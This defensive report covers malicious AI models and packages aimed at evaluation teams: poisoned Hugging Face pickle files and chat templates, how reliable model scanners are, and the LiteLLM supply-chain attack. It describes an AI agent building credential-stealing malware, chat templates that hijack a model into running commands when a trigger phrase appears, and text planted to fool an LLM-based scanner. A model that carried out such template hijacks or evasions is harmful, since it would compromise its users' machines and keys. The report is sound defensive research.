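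On November 24 JFrog reported an attack that it attributes with high confidence to an AI agent. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) gives a detailed account. The agent ran on ARTEX, a hacking system that combines AI agents with reconnaissance tools. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that researchers had found more than 1,400 ARTEX installations exposed online by early November. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent in this attack.

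The agent uploaded a fake Llama model with malicious code in three places: its Python files, two pickle files and its chat template. PyTorch's default restrictions would have blocked the pickle files, and the transformers package would have restricted what the template could do, so the Python files were the main danger to anyone with up-to-date software. The code collected credentials from a model server's environment settings and sent them to a repository on the Hub.

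Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine. The malware worked and published the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, uploaded a second model with no weights, and the Hub issued no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories that day. Only two were bait for users, judging by their names and JFrog's description. Nine tested a loading feature, and two were for storing stolen data.

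Two days later, Düzgün scanned the Hub's public model repositories for the Malspark project and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The account Mir2k had uploaded two of them, on November 22 and 24, with a Windows trojan hidden after the weights. Their chat templates were clean until November 26, when the uploader replaced them with templates that made the models begin every answer with a command. If the user ran the command, it would unpack and start the trojan, which could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency.

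The other account, timdedid, uploaded three identical files under different names. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the template instructed the model to download and run a script. This would work only if the model was running as an agent with command-line access. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

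Fogel and colleagues had demonstrated similar templates in the laboratory, and Düzgün presents these as the first used in real attacks on the Hub. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one of the timdedid files was still available from Ollama's model library that day, a match confirmed by its hash.

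The table lists these cases. A dash means that the account cited above gives no download count.

| Finder and date | Carrier | Payload | Downloads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog, 2024 | Pickle (goober2) | Reverse shell (goober2) | – | The account behind goober2 is gone |
| ReversingLabs, February 2025 | Pickle | Reverse shell | – | No scanner warning when found |
| Rapid7, updated July 2026 | Pickle | Remote access trojan | – | The Hub already showed a warning |
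| Independent report, March 2026 | Pickle | Reverse shell | 108 | Removed |
| HiddenLayer, May 2026 | Script the user starts | Infostealer | About 244,000, almost certainly inflated | Removed |
| Pluto Security, October 2026 | Repository code | Miner, sometimes a reverse shell | Over 32,000 | Main repository blocked, one copy still up on October 31 |
| JFrog, November 2026 | Repository code, pickle and template | Credential theft | – | 13 repositories disabled the same day |
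| Düzgün, November 2026 | GGUF template, in two cases with a hidden program | Trojan, or a script of unknown purpose | 2,428 | All five disabled, one copy still on Ollama on November 29 |

Criminals also use the Hub just to host files and web pages. In February 2026 the security company Bitdefender described a campaign that stored Android malware there, according to TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Repositories Abused in New Android Malware Campaign* (2026). Fadilpašić (2026), in *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, reports a similar campaign from December that aimed to lure online game players to an infostealer. Neither campaign threatens somebody loading a model, but both add to the headlines about malware on Hugging Face.

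### How common malicious models are

Published estimates of the share of malicious models differ by a factor of thousands, mostly because researchers count different things.

Zhao and colleagues made the first systematic count. They built a detection system called MalHug and ran it for three months on a copy of the Hub kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. MalHug looked for functions that an attacker could misuse, then traced what the surrounding code did with them, for example whether it read a password and sent it to another machine. Experienced researchers reviewed the results by hand. Among 705,991 models, they identified 91 as malicious. Of these, 76 were in pickle or a related format, and 15 were models for Keras, another machine-learning library, whose Lambda layers can store Python code.

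The study also found nine malicious loading scripts among 176,386 datasets. One of these sent details of the user's system and running programs to an outside server. Only 6,578 of the datasets had a loading script, so the rate among datasets that could run code this way was about 1.4 per 1,000.

Zhao and colleagues sorted the 91 malicious models by behavior. The main categories include remote control, theft of sensitive information and proof of concept. Because the proofs of concept were not working attacks, fewer than 91 models were uploaded to do harm. The researchers also saw malicious uploads rise, with the highest shares in the first half of 2024. This could be partly because Hugging Face and its users had had more time to find and remove the older uploads.

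Protect AI, a security company that scans models for Hugging Face, reported about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of the more than four million models it examined, according to The Next Web. That is almost 1.3% of models, a hundred times the rate that Zhao and colleagues found. But a model can contain an unsafe feature without being malicious. Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses in model files of a single Python function that Hugging Face labels unsafe, and could not find a malicious use among them. The Next Web treats warnings of this kind as confirmed malware when it concludes that the Hub has been "systematically compromised".

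Counts of poisoned chat templates differ for a similar reason. Düzgün's five malicious repositories are 1.5 per million of the 3,273,389 scanned. Most of the scanned repositories contain no GGUF file, so the rate among GGUF repositories is more useful to someone choosing one. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) puts the number of GGUF repositories on the Hub at 226,310, which makes the rate 2.2 per 100,000. *Canary*, an undated audit of about 185,000 GGUF models, reports 24 malicious templates, or 13 per 100,000. Its definition is wider and includes templates that add hidden instructions, suppress content or behave differently depending on what the user typed, even if they never try to run a program.

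| Count | Definition | Found | Examined | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Models with an unsafe or suspicious feature | 51,700 | Over 4 million models | Almost 13,000 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Models with malicious code, including proofs of concept | 91 | 705,991 models | 129 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Malicious loading scripts | 9 | 176,386 datasets | 51 |
| *Canary* | Templates that hijack a model's behavior | 24 | About 185,000 GGUF models | 130 |
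| Düzgün | GGUF models used in attacks | 5 | 226,310 GGUF repositories | 22 |

The counts in the table cover different kinds of attack, and none includes malicious models that Hugging Face had already deleted, so they are not evidence that the Hub became safer between 2024 and 2026.

Düzgün's scan gives a minimum for one type of attack. It checked 572,184 chat templates without running them, and the method also looks for data hidden in unused parts of GGUF files. Malicious Python code leaves no trace in either place, so the method would miss a repository like October's counterfeit Qwen2 models. It also does not detect backdoors trained into the weights. A well-disguised template might also have escaped notice.

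The scan ran on a single day, two days after Hugging Face had disabled the repositories in JFrog's case and the same day Mir2k switched on its templates. Anyone who had checked only the templates a day earlier would have passed both Mir2k models as clean.

There is still no good estimate of how common malware is in repository code. Siddiq and colleagues published their search for malware in January 2026, before the counterfeit Qwen2 campaign began.

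### Why downloads are not victims

Düzgün refers to more than 2,400 victims in the title but explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. One person may download a file several times, and automated systems and security researchers download files too. Düzgün concludes that at most 2,428 users could have been affected. That limit is not quite certain, because people can pass a file on, and the copy on Ollama had a separate 173 downloads.

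Most people who downloaded a file were probably not infected. The two Mir2k models were downloaded 1,946 times. Anyone who downloaded one before November 26 received the trojan but not the template that would prompt them to start it. Anyone who downloaded one later still had to run the command themselves, on Windows. The other 482 downloads were of the timdedid models, which could do nothing without an agent permitted to run commands. Cornelißen notes that nobody knows how many machines were infected.

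Attackers can also inflate download and like counts. The fake Privacy Filter gained about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer found that 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names in one of two patterns typical of automatic generation. The attacker most likely faked both counts, which would have misled a tester who takes popularity as a sign of safety.

What attackers gained is better evidence of harm. Pluto Security estimated that the main wallet behind the counterfeit Qwen2 models had received about $5,000 in cryptocurrency. Its researchers also saw nine machines, probably from one computing cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator stepped in. The campaign therefore reached real servers, although far fewer than the 28,412 downloads of a single repository might suggest. By contrast, both storage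 repositories in JFrog's case were empty, and ThreatRoundup reports no known victim apart from the agent itself.

### "Uncensored" models and safety testers

All five models that Düzgün found were advertised as "uncensored" or "abliterated", terms for models whose makers have removed their tendency to refuse harmful requests. One of the six related repositories in HiddenLayer's investigation also had "uncensored" in its name. The Hub hosted more than 6,500 models with tags of this kind in July 2026, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The great majority are presumably as advertised.

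Red-teamers may download these models to compare a model with and without its refusals, or to find out what it could do for a criminal who had removed them. The timdedid models also had "cyber" in their names, which could attract testers who measure hacking skills. It is reasonable to infer that safety testers are more exposed to this sort of bait than most users. But none of the finders reports that an uploader was targeting testers, and the same labels also appeal to hobbyists and criminals.

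By a rough calculation, a team that downloaded 200 GGUF repositories at random while all five malicious ones were online would have had about a 0.4% chance of getting at least one of them. If the team had picked the 200 from a pool of 6,500 uncensored models that included all five, the chance would have been about 14%. The true value of the second figure was probably lower, because the pool had had four months to grow since July. Downloading a malicious model would not by itself have infected anyone.

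The counterfeit Qwen2 campaign may match how testers work more closely than the Mir2k trojan does. The trojan was a Windows program, whereas the Qwen2 miners were made for Linux servers with graphics processors, which teams use to run large open models. Small test models are also a natural choice for checking that a new harness works before an expensive run. A tester who used one of the counterfeit models for this with `trust_remote_code` on would have run the attacker's code.

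None of these reports names an AI safety team as a victim, and no such team is publicly known to have been hit by a malicious model from a hub. This is only weak evidence that none has been. A team may not notice a stolen key for a long time, and if it does discover the theft, it may prefer to replace its keys quietly. Antipov's account of the Qwen2 campaign does not identify the owner of the nine machines.

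## How reliable model scanners are

A scanner inspects a model file for dangerous content without loading it. Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files, but none flagged the fake Qwen2 model found in March 2026. Scanners detect most of the malicious pickle files that researchers have collected from the Hub, but do much worse on files designed to evade them. They also flag many harmless models as dangerous.

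### Reading a pickle file without running it

A scanner finds the pickle program inside the model file, reads its instructions in order without running them, and records the name of everything they would import. It then compares the names with a list and reports the result. For the file that stores March 14, 2025, it would record one name, `datetime.date`.

Hugging Face uses an open-source scanner of this kind, Picklescan. According to the program's own description, copied on Socket, its report on a malicious model names the dangerous function, such as `eval`, which runs any text as Python code. A scan either finds malware, finds none, or fails.

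The Hugging Face Hub shows each pickle file's imports next to the file and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that this method is "not 100% foolproof" and that the company maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports as best it can.

### Forbidden functions or permitted functions

Some scanners use a list of forbidden functions and pass everything else. ModelScan, an open-source program from Protect AI, works mainly this way. Ordinary models seldom use a forbidden function, so false alarms are rare. But Python has a vast number of packages, and many contain functions that can run code indirectly. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) argues that nobody could list all these functions. Trail of Bits tested the Hub's scanners by uploading a malicious pickle file to its own repository, and none flagged it.

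Trail of Bits' own scanner, Fickling, uses a list of permitted functions and flags everything else. A function qualifies only if it cannot run code, read or change parts of other objects, import anything else or load more pickled data. Such a list can stop attacks that no researcher has seen before, but it also flags harmless models that need an unusual function. A scanner using a list of forbidden functions would pass the date file, because making a date is harmless, but one using a list of permitted functions would flag it unless somebody had added dates to the list.

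Companies disagree about which approach is better. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) argues that strict lists of permitted functions slow developers down and tempt them to turn the check off. JFrog prefers, and sells, a list of forbidden functions that a research team keeps current. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) doubt that one permitted list could suit every AI package, since each needs different functions and keeps changing.

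Picklescan combines the two lists and leaves the user to judge anything on neither. Of 8,859 pickle files that Qin and colleagues found in popular new repositories, Hugging Face labeled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The "caution" label left users to judge about a third of the files themselves. Liu and colleagues expect people who see many such warnings about harmless models to stop reading them. Even users who read the warnings may not recognize a dangerous function, because many have innocent-looking names.

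Even with a correct list, a scanner can misjudge a file, because the same function can be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. For example, Python's `getattr` looks up a part of an object by name. Many image-recognition models can't be rebuilt without it, but attackers can also use it to reach something dangerous. Qin and colleagues therefore built a scanner, DITTO, that also examines how a file uses each function. It simulates the Pickle Machine without performing any sensitive operation, extracts the steps that involve functions outside PyTorch's permitted list, and asks a language model whether those steps look like ordinary rebuilding or an attack.

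### What users see when scanners disagree

Hugging Face shows results from its own pickle scan, the antivirus program ClamAV, and scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. VirusTotal (2025), a service that collects the verdicts of many antivirus programs, added its results in October 2025. Hugging Face's documentation still says ClamAV cannot detect pickle attacks, but Cisco, which develops ClamAV, says the program can now detect risks in loading common model files.

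The Hub's overall label for a file is the most severe one that any scanner gives it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes how this worked for 11 test files that researchers uploaded with Hugging Face's permission, before VirusTotal joined the Hub's scanners. Three of the results are below. Skops is a format for models from scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library.

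| Test file | Pickle scan | ClamAV | Protect AI | JFrog | Overall label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious Keras model | Not a pickle | No issue | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Harmless Keras model with a Lambda layer | Not a pickle | No issue | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Malicious Skops model | Not a pickle | No issue | No issue | Not a model | Safe |

The rule caught the malicious Keras model, which only Protect AI's scanner detected, but it also flagged the harmless one because of a single scanner's false positive. The Skops result is the most worrying, because the Hub displayed "Safe" for a file that had not been checked, since none of the scanners supported its format.

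Seven of the 11 files were malicious. The Hub labeled four of them unsafe and two safe, and the seventh stayed in a queue without an overall label. It also labeled two of the four harmless files unsafe. The sample is too small to estimate an error rate, and most of the malicious files used flaws that the researchers had discovered themselves. But those flaws had already been public for several weeks, so the scanners' makers had had some time to respond.

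According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a file with no label may be waiting for a scan, or its scan may have failed, so a missing label doesn't mean the file is clean.

In a survey from the same study, 39 of 53 people who had loaded or shared models said they would be more comfortable using a hub with scanners. The researchers recruited respondents through social media and professional contacts, so the exact share means little. Still, a "Safe" label on a file that no scanner could read is likely to mislead some people who see it.

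### Why scanners miss malicious files

Most published scanner failures occur because the scanner's list is incomplete or because the scanner and the loader read the same file differently.

A file can reach the Pickle Machine by many routes, because AI packages accept several kinds of archive and compression, and PyTorch can load archives with some irregularities. A scanner has to find exactly the instructions that the loader would run. If it is stricter than PyTorch, it may stop with an error on a file that PyTorch would load. A similar mismatch helped the two nullifAI models get past Picklescan, which checked that a file was valid before scanning it, while Python runs the instructions as it reads them, as a researcher explained in CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*.

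Picklescan's published flaws illustrate both causes. Sonatype, a software security company, reported four in early 2025 and describes them in *Bypassing picklescan*. JFrog reported three more on June 29, 2025. The maintainer released a fix 65 days later, on September 2, and JFrog published the details on December 2.

More advisories about Picklescan followed in 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-3490* (2026) gives the highest severity score, 10 out of 10, to a gap that let attackers bypass the entire list of forbidden functions. OSV's *CVE-2026-53874* (2026) describes a dangerous call that Picklescan missed when an attacker disguised it. AhnLab's *Picklescan Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-53873)* covers another gap in the list. vuln.today, a site that collects advisories, describes a case in which Picklescan and PyTorch interpreted a file differently. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1788* (2026) describes an error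 in how both Picklescan and ModelScan read pickle instructions.

In the table, a dash means that the source cited above does not give the figure.

| Flaw | Cause | Severity (out of 10) | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1716 | Incomplete list | – | 0.0.23 |
| CVE-2025-1889, 1944 and 1945 | Scanner and loader differ | – | 0.0.23 |
| CVE-2025-10155 and 10156 | Scanner and loader differ | 9.3 each | 0.0.31 |
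| CVE-2025-10157 | Names on the list matched too narrowly | 9.3 | 0.0.31 |
| CVE-2026-53874 | Disguised call not recognized | 9.3 | 1.0.1 |
| Flaw described by vuln.today | Scanner and loader differ | 7.1 | 1.0.3 |
| CVE-2026-3490 | Incomplete list | 10.0 | 1.0.4 |
| CVE-2026-53873 | Incomplete list | – | 1.0.4 |
| PYSEC-2026-1788 | Error in reading instructions | 8.9 | – |

Seven of these 12 flaws came from how Picklescan read files, so a perfect list would not have prevented them. The advisory dates can also be misleading. OSV published the last advisory in July 2026, but Liu and colleagues had described what appears to be the same error in August 2025.

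Severity scores for scanner flaws need some interpretation, because a flaw does no damage until somebody loads a malicious file, and PyTorch's default restrictions may still block it. The score of 9.3 for CVE-2025-10157 seems high, because Picklescan still marked the file as suspicious, though not as dangerous.

*mmaitre314 picklescan Vulnerabilities*, a page that tracks Picklescan's flaws, lists 58 CVE records since 2025. None is in the US government's catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, but this is only mildly reassuring, since a successful attack of this kind would not set off the scanner. Picklescan is free to inspect and widely used, and researchers have evidently looked at it very closely, so the large number of records does not show that it is worse than other scanners. The records do show that an old copy is unsafe to rely on, so a tester who runs Picklescan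 should have at least version 1.0.4.

### Scans that never reach a verdict

Published accuracy figures often leave out files that a scanner could not process. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, August 2026) measured how much this omission matters. The eBay team built 170 pickle and PyTorch files and ran three open-source scanners on them. After grouping copies of the same file and setting aside deliberately broken ones, they had 70 malicious files and 65 harmless ones.

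| Scanner | Malicious: flagged | Malicious: missed | Malicious: no verdict | Harmless: flagged | Harmless: passed | Harmless: no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 22 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 45 | 20 |
| ModelAudit | 70 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 5 | 0 |
| Fickling | 60 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 15 |

ModelScan gave a verdict on only 67 of the 135 files. All 67 verdicts were correct, so it scored perfectly on the usual measures. If a harness treated unfinished scans as passes, 48 of the 70 malicious files would get through.

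ModelAudit caught every malicious file but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Fickling flagged every harmless file it assessed. Lan and colleagues point out that these alarms had a basis, because the harmless files contained constructs that can run code. A cautious organization might want to know about them. But when a scanner flags nearly every file, a tester learns little more from an alarm than that the file is a pickle.

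ModelAudit and Fickling each flagged all 48 malicious files that ModelScan had failed to finish scanning, so either could serve as a backup for ModelScan. Adding other scanners to ModelAudit caught no more malicious files and removed none of its false alarms.

All the files were artificial, so the percentages should not be applied to the Hub. The test setup may also have affected ModelScan's result. ModelScan took a median of 14.3 seconds per file here, compared with an average of 0.16 seconds in Qin and colleagues' study, where it completed 79.3% of its scans. Still, it left many files without a verdict in both studies.

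### Accuracy on real models

In October 2026, Qin and colleagues published tests of scanners on PickleBench, a set of 959 harmless models and 92 malicious ones, mostly from the Hub and earlier research. The two error rates cover only files that the scanner could process.

| Scanner | Files scanned (of 1,051) | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 s |
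| Picklescan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 s |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 s |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% | 4.2 s |

Picklescan's 0% excludes at least seven malicious files that it couldn't scan. These files were examples from Liu and colleagues' work, and all three older scanners failed on them. DITTO could read them because it lets the real AI package find the pickle program, then takes over just before the program runs.

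DITTO's result is clearly the best, which suggests that checking how a function is used is worth the extra four seconds. But there are reasons not to expect the same performance elsewhere. One team built both the scanner and the dataset, and none of the files came from an attacker who had studied DITTO. With only 92 malicious files, a perfect score is also statistically compatible with missing about 3% of similar attacks.

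DITTO's accuracy also depends heavily on the language model that makes the final judgment. The default, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, produced 20 false alarms over three runs, seven of which contradicted the model's own reasoning. GPT-4.1-nano missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly obvious demonstrations that did no real harm, while Gemini-3.1-flash-lite made no mistakes. An attacker could also put text in a file to persuade the language model that the file is safe. DITTO resisted one preliminary test of this, but its developers accept that a more sophisticated attempt might work.

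Fickling's 99.5% probably differs so much from its maker's results because the tests used different settings. The maker, Trail of Bits, reported that the scanner caught every malicious file in its test and correctly passed 99% of safe ones. Qin and colleagues used the default list, which permits only a few basic functions. Trail of Bits used a longer list for machine learning, which it had compiled from 3,000 pickle files in popular Hub repositories. Its safe test files also came from public Hub repositories, so a team with more unusual models should expect a false-alarm rate above 1%.

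Deciding which files are malicious is difficult. Qin and colleagues removed one model from the malicious set that Kellas and colleagues had used to test PickleBall, because it did nothing harmful when run in a sandbox.

### Files designed to avoid detection

Scanners do far worse when researchers try to evade them. Liu and colleagues identified 22 routes by which five AI packages load pickle data, and tried each with an obviously dangerous function. All four scanners in the study missed 19 of them. The researchers also found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse. Of these, 89% got past Protect AI's online scanner, which did best, and close to 100% got past the other three.

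The researchers reported their findings before publishing, and Protect AI updated its scanner and paid them $6,000. Other fixes came more slowly. Nvidia acknowledged one problem in its NeMo package but put off a decision for a year because it could not find a fix that left the package usable.

Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (July 2026) tested a new group of attacks in *ShadowPickle*. They added each of three variants to 1,000 harmless models, then ran five open-source tools on the 3,000 resulting files and 3,000 unmodified models.

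| Tool | Malicious files flagged (of 3,000) | Harmless files flagged (of 3,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Picklescan | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 2,681 | 0 |

Malicious files went undetected in 48.5% of the 15,000 tests on them. The most successful variant went undetected in 63% of its tests, and all 961 files that got past the restricted loader were of that variant. ModelTracer had the best balance of results. It loads the file and monitors what the computer does, so a tester has to run it in an isolated environment, and malware that waits or checks its surroundings can still go undetected.

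The researchers also uploaded five examples to the Hub. JFrog, Protect AI, VirusTotal and ClamAV raised no warning about any of them. Hugging Face's pickle scan marked two of the three variants as suspicious.

That result helps explain why Picklescan flagged 28.7% of harmless models in one study and none in the other. Qin and colleagues apparently counted its milder warnings about unknown functions, while Pradhan and colleagues did not. If those warnings count, Picklescan detects more attacks but also flags far more harmless files. A tester who writes a rule for handling scan results also has to decide whether to count them.

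Scanners can miss attacks that have already been published. Pradhan and colleagues also tested 57 files based on the functions Liu and colleagues had found a year earlier. Picklescan flagged seven and ModelScan flagged none, while Fickling and PyTorch's restricted loader, which both use lists of permitted functions, stopped all 57.

### What an alarm is worth

The chance that an alarm is right depends on both the scanner and how rare malicious files are. Suppose 1 file in 10,000 is malicious, which is close to the rate Zhao and colleagues found on the Hub, and a scanner checks a million files. If the scanner misses nothing and wrongly flags 0.7% of harmless files, as DITTO did on PickleBench, it will flag all 100 malicious files and about 7,000 harmless ones, so only about 1.4% of its alarms will be right.

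- 100 files are malicious, and the scanner flags all of them.
- 999,900 files are harmless, and the scanner flags 0.7% of these, or about 6,999.
- Of the 7,099 alarms, 100 are right, which is 1.4%.

If p is the share of files that are malicious and f is the false alarm rate, a scanner that catches every malicious file has a share of correct alarms equal to p / (p + f(1 − p)). With Picklescan's false alarm rate of 28.7% instead of 0.7%, about one alarm in 2,900 would be correct. But on PickleBench, about 93% of DITTO's alarms were correct, because almost 9% of the files were malicious. A benchmark with so many malicious files makes alarms look much more reliable than they would be on a hub.

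Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 of the popular files that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe" on its Hub and found them all harmless. Most were modified YOLO models, which need `getattr`. JFrog says its own scanner eliminates 96% of the false alarms from other scanners on the Hub, but this is a vendor's figure, and JFrog's scanner was among those that flagged the harmless Lambda layers.

An alarm that is right 1.4% of the time is still useful. A flagged file is about 140 times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random, and scanning a million files leaves about 7,100 that need a closer look. A team checking 200 pickle files with a scanner whose false-alarm rate is 0.7% would get one or two false alarms, and could read the instructions in those files by hand. If the rate were 28.7%, the team would get about 57 and would probably start ignoring the alarms.

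Testers who choose riskier models should also give alarms more weight. If 1 file in 100 were malicious, 59% of the alarms from the better scanner would be right.

### Scanning as one layer of defense

The best argument for scanning is that most known attackers have not tried very hard to hide. When Pradhan and colleagues ran the scanners on 85 malicious models from Zhao and colleagues' collection, Picklescan and ModelScan each caught 84. This result probably overstates how well the scanners protect users, because Zhao and colleagues found the models by looking for dangerous functions, and a better-hidden model might never have entered the collection. Scanning a file before loading it is still well worth doing, because it takes a fraction of a second and stops the common attacks.

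A tester can scan the downloaded copy instead of relying on the Hub's label, which also ensures the result applies to the exact file the harness will load. JFrog advises organizations to reject a model whenever a scan fails for any reason. This is sound advice for a safety team because many published attacks work by making the scanner fail, but the team will lose some harmless models unless it can examine them another way.

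A second scanner is most useful if it works differently from the first. Two programs that search for forbidden functions are likely to miss the same attacks, as Picklescan and ModelScan did with ShadowPickle. Pairing one of them with a scanner that flags any function not on a permitted list covers more attacks but leaves more files to review.

The pickle scans do not examine a repository's Python files, scripts that the user runs by hand, or the instructions in a chat template, and they cannot detect a backdoor in the weights. Weights in safetensors do not need these scans, but some older or more unusual files exist only as pickle. For those, both Sonatype and JFrog recommend loading the file in an isolated environment even after a clean scan.

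## The packages and tools a harness is built from

A tester who has checked every model file still has to trust the harness and the packages it depends on. In 2026, attackers put credential-stealing code into several Python packages used by AI developers. Researchers also found flaws in tools made for safety testing, although there is little evidence that anyone has exploited them.

### What one install command brings in

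Inspect's direct dependencies are the packages that Inspect itself requires, and its indirect dependencies are the packages that those packages require. The command `pip install inspect-ai` fetches both.

The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), the package page for a September release, lists 41 direct dependencies. Ten have no version limit and only one has an upper limit, so a fresh installation normally gets the newest release of almost everything. The institute also keeps a lock file that records exact versions for people developing Inspect, but installing the package with pip does not use it.

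The collection of pre-built tests has 15 direct dependencies, including Inspect, according to *inspect-evals 0.30.0*. Five of the others are also on Inspect's own list of 41, so the two lists together contain 15 + 41 − 5 = 51 packages. This total assumes that Inspect's list is the same in the slightly newer release that the collection needs.

Figures for garak, Nvidia's open-source red-teaming program, are less certain. depscope's *garak*, a page on a package-tracking site, lists 58 dependencies for version 0.14.1, including LiteLLM, a package for sending requests to many different models. This count may be too high, because the site probably includes optional packages that only some users install. depscope's *inspect-ai* lists 105 dependencies for a July release of Inspect, far more than the 41 direct dependencies in September.

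| Harness | Direct dependencies | Is LiteLLM one of them? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect 0.3.271 | 41 | No |
| Inspect Evals 0.30.0 | 15, including Inspect | No |
| garak 0.14.1 | Up to 58 | Yes, though possibly an optional one |

The total including indirect dependencies is larger and varies with the installation date, operating system and optional features. A tester can find it by installing the harness in an empty Python environment and running `pip list`.

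Developers can reduce the number of packages a harness requires. Since December 2025, the basic installation of LM Evaluation Harness has left out transformers and torch, according to EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026). Someone who tests only commercial models can add the packages for those without installing the ones for running models locally.

Each additional package adds code that can usually read the tester's API keys. garak can use keys from many companies, and its PyPI page lists connections to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft Azure, Amazon Bedrock, Cohere, Groq, Mistral, IBM and others.

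### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

LiteLLM gives programs a single interface to more than 100 models, so its users often keep keys for several providers in one place. The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a scanner from Aqua Security that looks for known flaws in software. Many projects run Trivy automatically whenever they build a release. It needs broad access to the build machine, which often holds the passwords for publishing the release.

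Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* reports that in late February, somebody exploited a misconfigured automated process in Trivy's repository and stole an access token. Aqua disclosed the theft on March 1 and began replacing its credentials, but it did not replace them all at once, and the attackers may have seen some of the new ones.

On March 19, a criminal group called TeamPCP used still-valid credentials to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's GitHub component to malicious code. Projects that selected a version by its label would then run the attackers' code, but those that specified a commit would not. Trivy's normal scan still ran after the malicious code and gave its usual output, so users saw no sign of a problem.

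In its *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM says it believes the compromise started with Trivy, which its release process used. The attackers uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI and left the source code on GitHub unchanged, so reviewing the public code would not have revealed the attack.

The malware in version 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. Thirteen minutes after uploading that version, the attackers uploaded version 1.82.8, whose malware ran every time Python started, even for a program that never used LiteLLM. It used a Python startup file ending in `.pth`, which is unrelated to the PyTorch checkpoints that share that ending. A tester who had version 1.82.8 in the same environment as Inspect would have started the malware just by running Inspect.

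Trend Micro found that the malware searched for more than 50 categories of sensitive data, including keys for AI models, cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys (which give access to other machines) and cryptocurrency wallets. It sent what it found to a server whose name resembled LiteLLM's. It could also install a backdoor and spread through a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run programs together.

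Callum McMahon of the research company FutureSearch discovered the attack by accident while testing a plugin for the code editor Cursor. The plugin depended indirectly on LiteLLM. A mistake in the malware made it start so many processes that it crashed machines. Trend Micro thinks the attack could otherwise have gone unnoticed for days or weeks.

According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the owner's account then closed the public warning on GitHub, and hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the LiteLLM author's accounts.

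### How long the malicious versions were available

Published accounts disagree about the date and the duration. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) dates the upload to March 27. LiteLLM and Trend Micro give March 24. The earlier date must be right, because LiteLLM was already updating its incident page on March 25.

The packages were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). This is the most reliable figure because PyPI received the warnings and quarantined the packages itself. LiteLLM reports about 40 minutes and Trend Micro about three hours. PyPI received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so a 40-minute window would have closed before then.

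The times below count PyPI's intervals from the first upload. The last row is from Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*.

| Time on March 24 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | Attackers upload version 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | Attackers upload version 1.82.8 |
| About 11:58 | PyPI receives the first report |
| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines the packages |
| By 16:00 | LiteLLM and PyPI delete both versions |

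PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two malicious LiteLLM versions. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gives over 40,000 for "a compromised version", so that figure may cover only one of them.

The download count also shows how common unpinned installation is. People and automated systems normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or roughly 258,000 times in 152 minutes. The 119,000 malicious downloads were about 46% of that, and PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations took the latest version. Most of the others had presumably pinned an older one. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the software and everything it needs, was safe because it had pinned an older version.

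### What happened at Mercor

The best-known victim of the LiteLLM attack is Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026). In early April, Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

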